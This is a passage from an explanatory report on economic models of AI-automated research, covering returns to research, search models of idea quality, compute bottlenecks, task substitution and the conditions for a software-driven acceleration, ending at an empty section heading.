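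The two-thirds weight on compute is uncertain. OpenAI's 2024 budget included about $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, so compute was 59% of the two combined. Ho and Whitfill got about 75% when they counted only research staff and included a wider range of costs, and they settled on a figure in between. Using compute's share of spending to measure its importance also assumes that OpenAI divides its money efficiently.

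Dividing by three also assumes that labour can partly replace compute. If research cannot progress without more compute, the acceleration does not happen, whatever the value of r. If labour can easily replace compute, a smaller correction is enough. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested this with data from four AI companies and got opposite answers from two versions of their model.

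### Experiments that could separate the effects

Labour, compute and software efficiency grew together, so more years of the same kind of data would do little to separate their effects. Ho and Whitfill argue for experiments instead. One would randomly assign researchers different compute budgets and compare how much they improve the software. This would show what extra compute contributes when the researchers are otherwise similar.

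Ho and Whitfill also propose testing whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If they usually do, researchers could make progress with small experiments, and a fixed supply of chips would hold them back less. A third kind of experiment would vary training data and algorithms separately. Ho and Whitfill would think an acceleration less likely if most past gains came from better data, though AI might learn to produce and filter data.

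Gundlach and colleagues carried out part of this programme by testing how efficiency gains change with scale, but they used only small models and did not vary the data. Checking the result at the scale of the leading models would take about as much compute as training one of them, which few organisations can afford.

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues published a wish list that still included the randomised trial. They suggest that companies randomly vary how much labour and experimental compute each research team gets, and acknowledge that this would be expensive. Replacing some of the human researchers with AI agents would make it cheaper. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would be opinions, but they would address the question that the historical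 data leave open.

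## Research as a search for the best of many draws

The growth equation does not explain why lambda and beta have the values they do, and the data on AI software give only imprecise estimates of them. Another family of models treats each idea as a random draw from a distribution of possible ideas and assumes that people use only the best idea found so far. Lambda and beta then follow from how many draws researchers make and how rare very good ideas are.

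### How the record rises with the number of draws

Suppose researchers have tried K ideas, all drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Each is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the latest one set a new record is 1/K. Adding up these chances for every draw (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ...) gives the expected number of records, which is about 7.5 after a thousand draws and 14.4 after a million. A thousandfold increase in draws therefore produces only about seven more records, whatever the shape of the distribution.

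The distribution determines how large the records are.

| Distribution of ideas | Expected best of 1,000 draws | Expected best of 1,000,000 draws | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 3.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 7.5 | 14.4 | 1.9 |
| Pareto, exponent 2 | 56 | 1,770 | 32 |

With the exponential distribution, each new record beats the old one by 1 on average, so the expected best equals the expected number of records. The normal distribution has a thinner upper tail, and its records get closer together. In a Pareto distribution, the chance that a draw exceeds x is x^(−alpha). When alpha is 2, ideas twice as good are a quarter as common, at every level of quality. Each record therefore beats the last by the same percentage on average, and the improvements compound.

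*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) proves a general rule behind these numbers. If Z is the best of K draws and F(x) is the chance that a single draw exceeds x, then the distribution of K × F(Z) approaches an exponential distribution with mean 1 as K grows. The best draw is below x only if all K draws are, which has probability (1 − F(x))^K. When F(x) equals m/K, this is the probability that K × F(Z) exceeds m, and it equals (1 − m/K)^K, which approaches e^(−m) as K grows.

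Ignoring luck, the record after K draws is about the level that one draw in K exceeds, so the next draw has about a 1/K chance of beating it. If F(Z) is the chance that a draw exceeds the record Z, solving F(Z) = 1/K shows how Z grows with K. It grows as K^(1/alpha) for a Pareto distribution, but only as the logarithm of K for an exponential distribution.

### From draws to the growth equation

Kortum's *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997) used a search model to explain why patenting in the United States, like productivity growth, had stayed roughly constant as the research workforce multiplied. If only record draws are worth patenting, the number of patents a year is the number of new draws that year divided by K, the total number of draws so far. That ratio is the growth rate of K. If the research workforce grows at a steady rate, K eventually grows at that rate too, so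 the number of patents a year is constant.

A constant flow of records produces steady productivity growth only if the average record is the same percentage improvement however advanced the technology already is. Kortum (1994), in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, proves that only the Pareto distribution has this property.

The Pareto assumption also leads back to the idea production function. If each unit of research effort pays for one draw, then dK/dt = E. The record is A = K^(1/alpha), leaving out luck, so K = A^alpha. Differentiating gives:

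dA/dt = (1/alpha) × K^(1/alpha − 1) × E = (1/alpha) × E × A^(1 − alpha)

This is Jones's equation with lambda equal to 1 and beta equal to alpha. The returns to research, r, equal 1/alpha, so full automation makes progress accelerate by itself only if alpha is below 1.

If alpha is below 1, the tail is so heavy that the distribution has no finite mean, and a typical record is more than twice as good as the one it replaces. Kortum assumed an alpha above 1 and noted that estimates from industrial research generally implied values above 10. Bloom and colleagues found an r of about 0.32 for the American economy, which corresponds to an alpha of about 3. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for AI software correspond to alphas between 0.5 and 0.8, or between 1.6 and 2.5 after their correction for fixed compute.

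Values below 1 look implausible given the improvements that AI developers make. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) describes a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Since May 2024, 77 successive records have cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes, so the average record raised the speed by less than 5%. A single search could not have produced this series, because 77 records would take about 10^33 draws.

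A more likely explanation is that software has many parts, each with its own search, and that gains in different parts multiply. If researchers spread their effort evenly over a fixed number of parts, r equals the number of parts divided by alpha. With ten parts and an alpha of 5, r is 2, even though a typical new record improves its own part by only 15%. Self-sustaining acceleration is therefore possible even when individual improvements are small. But Gundlach and colleagues found that gains did not multiply perfectly when they combined improvements, and nobody knows how many independent parts AI software has.

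Thinner tails are less favourable to acceleration. In a single search with an exponential distribution, beta is no longer constant, and r falls from about 0.14 after a thousand draws to 0.07 after a million, so automation cannot sustain an acceleration. A lognormal distribution, in which the natural logarithm of quality follows a normal distribution, lies in between. If that logarithm has a standard deviation of 4, r is about 1.2 after a thousand draws and 0.8 after a million, so an acceleration could begin and later die out.

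### Combining old ideas

In the model so far, researchers get one draw for each unit of effort. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, suggests that the number of possible draws might grow much faster, because new ideas are combinations of old ones, as when plant breeders cross existing varieties, and each success can go into later combinations.

The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* works through an example in which researchers test pairs of ideas. A hundred ideas form 4,950 pairs. If 1% of the pairs are useful, testing them all yields 49 new ideas, and the resulting 149 ideas form 6,076 further pairs. Growth looks roughly exponential for several rounds. Then, in one round, the number of untested pairs jumps from under two million to more than 150 million. At a million dollars per test, the entire US GDP of 2020 would have paid for only 21 million tests. From then on, progress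 depends on the resources available for testing. Weitzman concluded that growth is ultimately limited by people's ability to process potential ideas, more than by their ability to generate them.

Jones combines this picture with Kortum's. An idea is a recipe that includes or leaves out each of N ingredients, so there are 2^N recipes, each with its own random quality. If N grows at a constant percentage rate, the number of recipes grows so fast that even an exponential distribution of quality yields steady growth, because the record rises with the logarithm of the number of recipes, which is proportional to N. With a normal distribution, the record's percentage growth rate is half that of N. With a lognormal distribution, the growth rate would rise without limit instead of staying steady.

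Patent counts can help test the two accounts. Steady growth needs only a constant flow of records if draws are Pareto, because each record is large, but it needs more and more of them if the tails are thin and records are small. American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, consistent with Kortum's prediction. In 2019 they received 186,000, and the total including foreign inventors was 390,000. Jones calculates that in Kortum's model such a rise would have increased economic growth eightfold, which did not happen.

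But the legal meaning of a patent has changed, so patent counts from different periods may not be comparable. This is less of a problem for a measure of breakthrough patents based on how much their text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. That measure rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century but was fairly flat between 1950 and 1980. The evidence leans towards thin tails but doesn't rule out Kortum's version.

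For AI, the recipe model makes thin tails less of an obstacle. In its simplest form, each unit of research effort adds a fixed number of ingredients, regardless of how many have already been found. With an exponential distribution, the record is proportional to the number of ingredients, N, so dA/dt is proportional to E. Lambda and beta are then both 1, which puts r exactly at the threshold of 1. With a normal distribution, beta is 2 and r is 0.5. If known ingredients make it easier to evaluate new ones, r is higher in both cases.

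These values depend on researchers being able to consider every recipe. When there are 30 ingredients, adding one more creates about a billion new recipes. With 266 ingredients, there are roughly as many recipes as atoms in the observable universe. Jones replies that most combinations are like chicken ice cream, which people can reject without making it, and that chess grandmasters find strong moves among a rapidly growing number of possibilities. But *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* points out that growth in the model would slow if each recipe took some effort to assess, because the number of recipes needed for each improvement would rise faster than the resources for checking them.

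### More draws or better selection

A search model also turns research into waiting times. Suppose that a particular breakthrough requires an idea above a certain quality. The expected wait is:

expected wait = 1 / (draws per month × chance per draw)

A laboratory that tests a thousand ideas a month, each with a one-in-a-million chance of working, would wait an average of 1,000 months, or more than 80 years, for a success. Testing ten times as many ideas a month would cut the average wait to 100 months.

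Better ideas can shorten the wait much more. A one-in-a-million draw from a normal distribution lies 4.75 standard deviations above the mean. If the whole distribution moves up by one standard deviation, the same breakthrough lies 3.75 standard deviations above the new mean, and the chance per draw rises nearly 90-fold. The thousand-month wait falls to less than a year at the same rate of testing.

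The advantage of better ideas over more tests depends on how rare the breakthrough is and on the shape of the distribution's tail. If idea quality is normally distributed, improving every idea by one standard deviation makes a one-in-a-hundred breakthrough about nine times as likely, and rarer breakthroughs gain more. With an exponential distribution, the same shift multiplies the chance by 2.7 for any threshold above the new minimum. With a Pareto distribution whose exponent is 2, making every idea twice as good raises the chance fourfold, which is less than the gain from running ten times as many tests.

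The ability to choose promising ideas before testing them is often called research taste. Choosing is more limited than producing better ideas. Picking one idea out of 20 to test can raise the chance of a breakthrough per test at most 20-fold, because a batch of 20 is at most 20 times as likely as one idea to contain a breakthrough. To get a nearly 90-fold gain from selection alone, a laboratory would need almost 90 candidates for every test and near-perfect judgement. Abundant AI-generated ideas and good taste therefore work best together. Extra candidates add nothing if the judge cannot tell good ones from bad and the number of tests stays fixed.

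Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Commercial Innovation*, model AI as a map that ranks candidates before costly tests. Their examples include drug discovery, where chemists estimate that more than 10^60 small molecules are possible. The company Atomwise used AI to screen a vast library of compounds and sent each participating university team 72 of them to test. In this model, failed tests still have some value because their data improve the map.

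Even when the number of tests and the chance of success per test are known exactly, the date of a breakthrough is very uncertain. If the average wait is 100 months, there is a 10% chance that the breakthrough arrives within 11 months and a 10% chance that it takes more than 230. A forecast that depends on one missing idea is less reliable than a forecast of total progress across many separate searches, where lucky and unlucky runs partly cancel out.

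### Agents that can reach only some of the ideas

In the models so far, an AI researcher draws from the same distribution as a human one. Cunningham and Shetty, who work at METR, drop this assumption. They picture possible improvements as apples on a tree. People can reach every apple, although finding them takes time. AI agents search more cheaply but reach only up to a certain height. If h is the share of apples within the agents' reach, the share left on the tree is:

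apples remaining = h × e^(−human search − agent search) + (1 − h) × e^(−human search)

Each search term is the money spent on searching multiplied by the rate at which it finds apples. Agent search appears only in the part of the formula for the low apples.

If agents can reach half of the apples and find those ten times as fast per dollar as people, they are the cheaper choice until they have picked eight-ninths of the apples within their reach, or 44% of the tree. Picking these costs a little over a third of what it would have cost with people. After that, people are cheaper because so few low apples are left, although agents still find those ten times as fast per dollar. If agents carried on alone, they would fall behind people working alone on the same budget once each group had spent about three times what the agents had spent by the point where people became cheaper.

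After the switch, a dollar spent on people removes the same percentage of the remaining apples as before the agents arrived. A new generation of agents therefore causes a jump in progress but doesn't change the later rate. In the usual growth models, better AI keeps adding to research effort and speeds up progress for longer.

The evidence that Cunningham and Shetty collected in spring 2026 is consistent with agents being useful but limited. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent try about 700 changes to the training of a small language model over two days. About 20 helped, and together they cut training time by about 11%. In the training contest, two improvements made with AI saved about 1% each, while Muon, a training method that people had devised for the same contest, saved 21%.

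Cunningham and Shetty roughly estimate that an agent's improvements to a well-studied program were worth between a week and a month of professional work. Running the agent twice would not double this, because the first run would already have made most of the improvements the agent could find. These results describe the agents of that time, and in the model each generation can find improvements that the last could not.

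Two companies with equally efficient software could therefore get very different benefits from the same agents. If only people have optimised the software at one company, while agents have already worked on it at the other, the first company has more easy improvements left for agents to find. The growth equation cannot represent this difference because it describes the state of technology with a single number, A.

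In one version of the model, agents improve AI itself, so each harvest raises the height the next generation can reach. If reaching one centimetre higher yields enough apples to raise the next generation's reach by more than a centimetre, the gains keep growing without human help. This depends on how densely apples hang just above the agents' current reach, so acceleration could start in a dense part of the tree and stop in a sparse one. Cunningham and Shetty present this version as a proof of concept and do not estimate the density.

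The model covers only the work agents do on their own, not the help they give human researchers. That help would raise the rate at which humans make discoveries, so it could produce a lasting speedup in progress even if agents could not make the hardest discoveries themselves.

### Where automated researchers choose to search

Even if agents can reach distant ideas, people may have no reason to direct them to do so. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) studies how companies choose the distance between the ideas they combine. Distant combinations fail more often but bring larger gains when they succeed. A company that succeeds earns a monopoly profit until the next innovation replaces its product.

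AI favours bolder research by making every combination easier, especially distant ones. But it also discourages it by helping rivals and drawing new companies into research, which ends a discoverer's monopoly sooner. In the model, distant discoveries shorten that monopoly further because they open up more opportunities for later researchers.

In the baseline simulation, companies search further afield until AI does about 80% of research tasks, then move back towards safer combinations. In another simulation, they start moving back at about 25%, but growth in knowledge keeps rising until AI does about 70% of tasks, because more frequent discoveries make up for smaller ones. After that, growth slows.

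The retreat comes from competition for temporary profits, and it happens even though the AI keeps getting better at distant combinations. If distant discoveries did not create extra opportunities for rivals, more automation would never shorten the search distance in this model. A company confident of keeping its lead would also have less reason to retreat. The simulations use chosen parameter values, so the 80% and 25% figures illustrate the mechanism and do not predict when the retreat would occur.

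Bazzichi and colleagues also cite evidence on how scientists use AI. In one large study of the natural sciences, researchers who adopted AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics narrowed by almost 5%. But after the protein-structure program AlphaFold2 appeared, basic research shifted towards proteins whose structures had been unknown. AI can evidently narrow or widen a search, depending on where it makes work easier.

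### Repeated draws and a changing pool of ideas

Narrowing matters for the growth equation because progress in the search models depends on the number of independent draws. If a hundred copies of an AI system propose the same idea, they have made one draw. Duplication by a constant factor would delay progress without changing r, but duplication that gets worse as the number of copies rises would lower lambda. For example, if the number of distinct ideas grew with the square root of the number of copies, lambda would be 0.5, and alpha would have to be below 0.5 for acceleration to sustain itself.

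Recipes that share most of their ingredients are likely to have similar quality. Jones leaves this case for later work but expects the main result to hold if the similarity falls quickly as recipes share fewer ingredients, because each group of related recipes could then count as one draw.

The models also assume that the distribution of possible ideas never changes. Jones argues that a fixed distribution can still account for discoveries that depend on earlier ones, as smartphones depended on radio and semiconductors, because inventions become ingredients and some recipes can't be made until their ingredients exist. For simplicity, Kortum left out the possibility that discoveries improve later ideas, and suggested adding it by letting research successes shift the distribution.

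Such a shift can change whether the model predicts acceleration. Suppose that a 1% rise in A makes every new Pareto draw s per cent better, either because old discoveries improve later ideas or because better AI systems have better ideas. Beta then falls from alpha to alpha × (1 − s). With an alpha of 2, beta drops below the threshold of 1 once s exceeds 0.5. At an s of 1, beta is zero and the result is Romer's original equation. An alpha estimated from human research therefore doesn't settle whether AI progress would accelerate, because it doesn't measure how much the ideas of AI systems doing research would improve as their software did.

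Patent records show signs of both depletion and renewal. *Inventing by combining pre-existing technologies* (Clancy, 2018) tested a model in which inventors use up the best combinations but also learn from past successes which technologies work together. More than 80 years of American patents were consistent with both effects. *Combinations of technology in US patents, 1926–2009* (Clancy, 2018) found that patents had made fewer and fewer new connections between technologies since the 1950s, which would leave later inventors with less to build on. Jones cites other research finding that the share of patents with a new combination rose from half in the nineteenth century to more than three-quarters in recent decades.

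## Tasks and inputs that hold research back

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, one step after another, and AI speeds up 90 of those hours tenfold. Those 90 hours shrink to nine and the other ten stay the same, so the project takes 19 hours and is about 5.3 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take ten hours, so speeding up that part alone could never make the whole project more than ten times as fast. Computer scientists call this kind of limit Amdahl's law.

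The law explains why forecasters use two measures of AI's help. The labour uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies the work researchers get done, before other inputs limit the result. The AI-driven speed-up, which is smaller, is the factor by which AI raises the overall pace of AI progress. The idea production function treats research effort, E, as a single quantity, so economists split E into its inputs to show the difference.

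### How easily one input replaces another

The usual tool is the constant-elasticity production function. With labour, L, standing for the work of people and AI systems together, and w for the weight of experimental compute, it is:

E = (w × compute^p + (1 − w) × L^p)^(1/p), where p = (sigma − 1) / sigma

Sigma, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, is higher when one more easily replaces the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use sigma per cent more compute per worker. At a sigma of 0, research needs the two inputs in fixed proportions, so extra labour without extra compute is useless.

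The table shows how research effort changes when labour grows and compute stays fixed. Compute has a weight of two-thirds, as in the earlier correction for fixed compute.

| Sigma | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.0 times the effort | 126 times | No limit |
| 1 | 2.2 times | 10 times | No limit |
| 0.5 | 1.43 times | 1.50 times | 1.5 times |
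| 0.3 | 1.19 times | 1.19 times | 1.19 times |
| 0 | No change | No change | No change |

When sigma is below 1, p is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows, leaving only the compute term. Effort can then rise by at most a factor of (1/w)^(sigma/(1 − sigma)). This ceiling can still be high, at about 38 for a sigma of 0.9, so a sigma slightly below 1 may give similar results to a sigma of 1 over the range that matters for a forecast.

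### Research as a set of tasks

The same function can combine tasks instead of inputs. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) describes research as many tasks divided between people and machines. It sets sigma below 1. If sigma were above 1, accumulating machines would make growth explode even without further automation, which has not happened.

In their model, automating one more batch of tasks raises growth only temporarily. People move to the remaining tasks and do more of each, so progress speeds up, but ideas keep getting harder to find and the growth rate falls back. A lasting increase requires continued automation. If machines take over q per cent of the remaining human tasks each year, effective research effort eventually grows by q / (1 − sigma) per cent a year, even with a constant number of researchers.

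For example, at a sigma of 0.5, automating 5% of the remaining tasks each year raises the yearly growth rate of research effort by ten percentage points. With a lambda of 1, a beta of 2 and a workforce growing by 4% a year, technology would grow by 7% a year instead of 2%. That rate would stay constant even as the share of tasks done by humans approached zero.

Aghion and colleagues connect this result to Baumol's cost disease, the tendency for spending to shift towards whatever is essential and slow to improve. When machines make some tasks cheap, the remaining human tasks account for a larger share of the total cost. In one of their simulations of the whole economy, machines eventually do almost every task, yet labour still earns about two-thirds of all income.

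Full automation removes the human limit, so growth can become explosive if past ideas still help researchers find new ones. With a sigma of exactly 1, growth can become explosive even while people still do some of the tasks. The model implies that a laboratory could automate nearly all of its research and see only a faster steady pace. Any self-sustaining acceleration would require automating the last tasks or a rate of automation that keeps increasing.

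In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones calculates how much a laboratory with a fixed budget would gain from AI. The gain depends on how many tasks AI can do, how well it does them and how strongly the other tasks limit progress. In his main examples, sigma is 0.5, a third of the budget initially goes to machines and other non-labour inputs, and machines already do half of the tasks.

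| Change in AI | Initial rise in the pace of progress |
|---|---|
| Unlimited productivity on half of the existing machine tasks | 1.44 times |
| Unlimited productivity on all existing machine tasks | 2.25 times |
| Machines take over all human tasks, at their current average productivity | 2.25 times |
| Machines take over 25% of human tasks, with unlimited productivity | 4 times |
| Machines take over 90% of human tasks, with unlimited productivity | 225 times |

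A tenfold speed-up requires machines to take over about half of the human tasks, however productive they are. Beyond that point, the productivity they need falls quickly as they take over more tasks. Machines that take over 60% of human tasks have to become about 100 times as productive as they are now, while those that take over 80% have to become only about ten times as productive.

The 225-fold gain exceeds the tenfold limit that Amdahl's law sets when people still do a tenth of their former tasks, because it is the product of three factors. Moving people off automated tasks lets ten times as many work on each remaining task, which gives a factor of ten, as in Amdahl's law. Substitution gives another factor of ten, because at a sigma of 0.5 abundant results from automated tasks partly make up for scarce results from the others. The tasks that machines already did contribute the last factor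 of 2.25.

Both of the larger factors could be much smaller in AI research. At a sigma of 0.3, the gain from substitution is 2.7 instead of 10. If the remaining task is waiting for an experiment to finish on a fixed number of chips, moving more people to it doesn't help. So 90% automation can speed up research either modestly or enormously.

Benjamin Jones bases the value of 0.5 on an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, where it was roughly the median estimate. That study compared teams made up of different people, so its results may not apply when machines replace people. The history of computing provides looser support. A computer can invert in a minute a matrix that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, but economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. In pure mathematics or software design, however, thinking may be nearly all of the work, so the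 same reasoning allows very large gains.

This model implies that the date of a tenfold speed-up depends on when AI can do somewhat more than half of researchers' tasks, which could be well before full automation. It doesn't predict when that will happen. The figures describe the initial effect on progress, and diminishing returns would then reduce the growth rate.

### Weak links in the whole economy

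Most economists who expect slow effects from AI are thinking of the whole economy. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use the history of American automation to project its future. They call the tasks that limit output "weak links" and set sigma at 0.3. They asked ChatGPT's research tool how many tasks machines had taken over in each period, a step they describe as "heroic".

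By one estimate, machines' productivity at the tasks they do has risen at least three percentage points a year faster than people's since 1950. Automation helps mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve rapidly. If machines had kept improving after 1950 but taken over no new tasks, at least 87% of the productivity growth in American private business up to 2023 would have been lost. The figure is 57% if the elasticity of substitution between tasks (sigma) is 0.1.

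The result depends much more on ChatGPT's answers than on sigma. If automation proceeded at half the rate ChatGPT reported, the estimated minimum gap between machines and people in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The historical evidence for this mechanism is so far weak, although the arithmetic of weak links doesn't depend on that evidence.

Jones and Tonetti illustrate that arithmetic with software, which makes up about 2% of American output. Unlimited productivity in everything software now does would raise output by about 2% at a sigma of 0.5, and by less at 0.3. Unlimited productivity in cognitive work worth a third of output would raise total output by less than a fifth at a sigma of 0.3. These calculations leave other work unchanged, so they don't count what displaced workers could do elsewhere. If those workers were equally productive in the remaining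 tasks and all the other inputs could move too, the gain in the cognitive work example would be nearly 80%.

Their projections also let automation speed up research, which leads to more automation. If machines keep improving relative to people as they have in private business, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead follows the pattern of the computer industry, and machines can eventually do every task, income becomes infinite in the model around 2060. In both cases the acceleration is slow for decades, because the remaining human tasks hold back the rest. Charles Jones likewise concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that the vast majority of weak links have to disappear before growth accelerates.

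The projections assume that producing ideas takes the same mix of tasks as producing other goods, so research is automated at the same pace as, for example, construction and elder care. AI companies could automate their own research much earlier, so the projected dates are not forecasts for AI research. The projections are more informative about how long a fast acceleration in AI software might take to show up in the wider economy.

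### Do experiments limit AI research?

In AI research, the most important candidate for a weak link is experimental compute. An automated researcher can propose a change to a training method in seconds, but testing it still requires chips. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far labour can replace those tests.

Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. With one observation per company per year, and some companies founded late in the period, there are only 27 observations. Each combines the number of employees, their average pay, the rental price of chips and an estimate of research compute. Sigma can be estimated from how companies responded as the price of compute fell relative to wages:

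log(research compute / employees) = constant + sigma × log(wage / price of compute)

Sigma is above 1 if companies bought so much more compute that its share of their spending rose, and below 1 if that share fell. The estimate in this version of the model is 2.58, so labour can easily replace compute.

The second version uses a different input, the number of experiments a company can run near the size of the leading models. Researchers may need experiments this large because tests on small models may reveal little about the largest ones. Whitfill and Wu calculate this number by dividing research compute by the compute used for training. They then estimate sigma at −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative sigma, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A sigma of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

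The two versions disagree because computing got cheaper while large experiments got more expensive. Models grew so quickly that the price of a single test near full size rose faster than wages. Companies devoted a growing share of their spending to compute throughout. This indicates that compute easily substitutes for labor if the input is raw compute, since the share grew as the price fell. But if the input is large experiments, the share grew despite rising prices, which indicates that companies could not do without them.

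A statistical argument supports the second version. If raw compute were the right input, adding the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate of sigma, but the estimate changed completely. However, the data for the second version are worse. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute in most years, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of large experiments constant for every company and year, and they warn that the estimate of sigma could be badly wrong as a result. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for OpenAI in 2024, that final training runs used only a tenth of the company's research and development compute.

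The first version's headline estimate is sensitive to the data and method used. Sigma falls to 1.49 when only data from 2020 onwards is used, and the margin of error is wide enough to include 1. It falls to 0.89 when the price of compute is calculated differently. Whitfill and Wu call these results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the dividing line of 1. Even at 0.89, unlimited labour could raise research effort about 30-fold if compute has a two-thirds weight. The choice between the two versions matters more than whether the first gives an estimate slightly above or below 1.

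Whitfill and Wu also work out when growth would become explosive after full automation if compute stayed fixed. In the notation used here, the conditions are:

| Sigma | Condition |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | Lambda exceeds beta |
| Exactly 1 | Lambda times the weight of labour exceeds beta |
| Below 1 | Beta is below 0, so ideas get easier to find |

They consider the last condition implausible, since human researchers working alone could then have caused an explosion.

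If large experiments are the true limit, software progress does not remove it in this model. More efficient training reduces the compute a given experiment needs, but it also makes the leading models effectively larger, so an experiment near their size needs as much compute as before. Learning more from small experiments would help more. If an experiment with a thousandth of the compute predicted the full-sized result, a company could run a thousand times as many. Human researchers already do some of this, but a constant advantage from it does not affect whether growth accelerates. AI would ease the limit if it kept getting better at predicting large results from small experiments.

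If substitution is easy, a software acceleration could begin as soon as AI can do all the research, provided returns are high enough. If substitution is nearly impossible, full automation changes the pace much less, and progress afterwards depends on how many experiments companies can afford. The world's AI computing power has been doubling about every seven months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. In the second version of the model, this added computing power speeds up research only if companies use it for more experiments instead of larger models. The time each experiment and training run takes is a separate limit.

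Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive. They add other possible bottlenecks, including high-quality data and the compute needed to run automated researchers. The evidence so far doesn't justify assuming either easy substitution or a hard limit by default.

### Links between software, hardware and the economy

The argument from fixed compute is weaker if AI also helps to produce compute. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model a network of research sectors in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive. Better chips, for instance, can run more automated researchers, which can help to design better chips. In a second feedback loop, higher economic output pays for more research, which raises output further.

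Growth becomes explosive if the two kinds of loop together outweigh diminishing returns. To write this in symbols, let M be a table of elasticities, in which the entry M_ij is the percentage rise in the speed of progress in sector i when the level of technology in sector j rises by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues give the condition as:

largest eigenvalue of M > 1

The largest eigenvalue measures the combined strength of all the loops. With one sector, it is the elasticity of dA/dt with respect to A, and the condition reduces to the usual one for self-sustaining acceleration.

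Links between two sectors can make both accelerate even if neither would on its own. Suppose that a 1% improvement in software speeds up software progress by 0.8% and hardware progress by 0.4%, while a 1% improvement in hardware speeds up hardware progress by 0.5% and software progress by 0.4%. Growth in each sector would fade on its own, because 0.8 and 0.5 are both below 1. Together the sectors accelerate, because the product of the two cross-effects (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16) exceeds the product of the amounts by which 0.8 and 0.5 fall short of 1 (0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10). An estimate of the returns to software research alone could therefore fall below the threshold for acceleration even if the whole network was above it.

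In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research and just 5% of research in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. Growth on such a path can look modest at first. In the simplest equation that reaches infinity after six years, the growth rate is 1.2 times its starting value after one year, twice after three, and six times after five.

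Davidson and colleagues also reply to the weak-links argument, concluding that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if tasks are automated fast enough. The model by Aghion and colleagues helps to show how fast that is. Automating a constant percentage of the remaining human tasks each year produces steady growth, so growth accelerates only if that percentage keeps rising as technology improves.

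*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this link into a model of AI research. A 1% improvement in technology shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do by mu per cent. It also makes AI researchers more productive for each unit of compute. When the human tasks are the limiting factor, combining this with the growth equation gives the following condition for acceleration:

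lambda × mu / (1 − sigma) > beta

If sigma is 0.5, and lambda is 1.40 and beta 1.01 as in the 17-month example, mu has to exceed 0.36. Each doubling of software efficiency would then have to remove at least 22% of the tasks that still needed people. With a less favourable lambda of 0.7 and beta of 1, it would have to remove at least 39%. If there were some tasks that AI could never do, the condition would eventually fail, however quickly the other tasks were automated. The model leaves out experimental compute, so meeting the condition would solve the shortage of human labour but not of experiments.

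The disagreement about timing is narrower than the dates suggest. Jones and Tonetti also get infinite growth once the last weak links disappear, but they expect machines to take over tasks at past rates, which puts it decades away. Davidson and colleagues get infinite growth within six years because they start with software research fully automated. Neither result shows how quickly AI will take over the hardest tasks in AI research.

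### Uneven automation and growth spurts

AI will probably improve faster at some parts of AI development than at others. Cunningham and colleagues expect larger gains where checking a result takes few resources, as in making a finished model run faster, than where it takes many, as in designing a new type of model. In their account of growth spurts, this unevenness could start an acceleration and then end it.

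Take the earlier case of two training processes, of which AI improves only the second. If A1 and A2 are their efficiencies, overall efficiency is given by:

1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

A 1% gain in A2 then raises A by 1% times the second process's share of total compute. As that process needs less compute, its share falls, so further gains in A2 raise A by less. The feedback loop also weakens, because AI's ability to do research depends on overall efficiency.

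With the parameters of the 17-month example, this can happen quickly. Suppose the second process initially accounts for 90% of the compute. Overall progress accelerates at first, but only while that share stays above about 84%. The share falls to this level once the second process has become 1.75 times as efficient, when overall efficiency has risen by only about 60%. If AI improves everything, the same lambda and beta produce a 512-fold gain, and progress is still accelerating at the end.

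A spurt can also end when a process reaches a natural limit. Kernels are the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. If they already use half of the chip's capacity, perfecting them can at most double their speed, however quickly AI finds the improvements. Other algorithms have improved by many orders of magnitude and may have much further to go.

Progress could pick up again if AI learned to improve the neglected process. Uneven automation might therefore produce spurts separated by slower periods. A forecaster who extrapolated from a spurt would expect large gains too early, while one who extrapolated from a slowdown could miss the next spurt. To tell a spurt from a slowdown, companies would need to record which parts of development AI is speeding up and how much of the total cost those parts still account for.

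## How long each round of improvement takes

The growth equation treats software improvement as continuous, so every gain speeds up research the moment someone finds it. In practice, a company has to design, train and test a new system before that system can help build the next one. Leaving out this delay matters most when the equation predicts very fast growth.

### Doublings that add up to infinity

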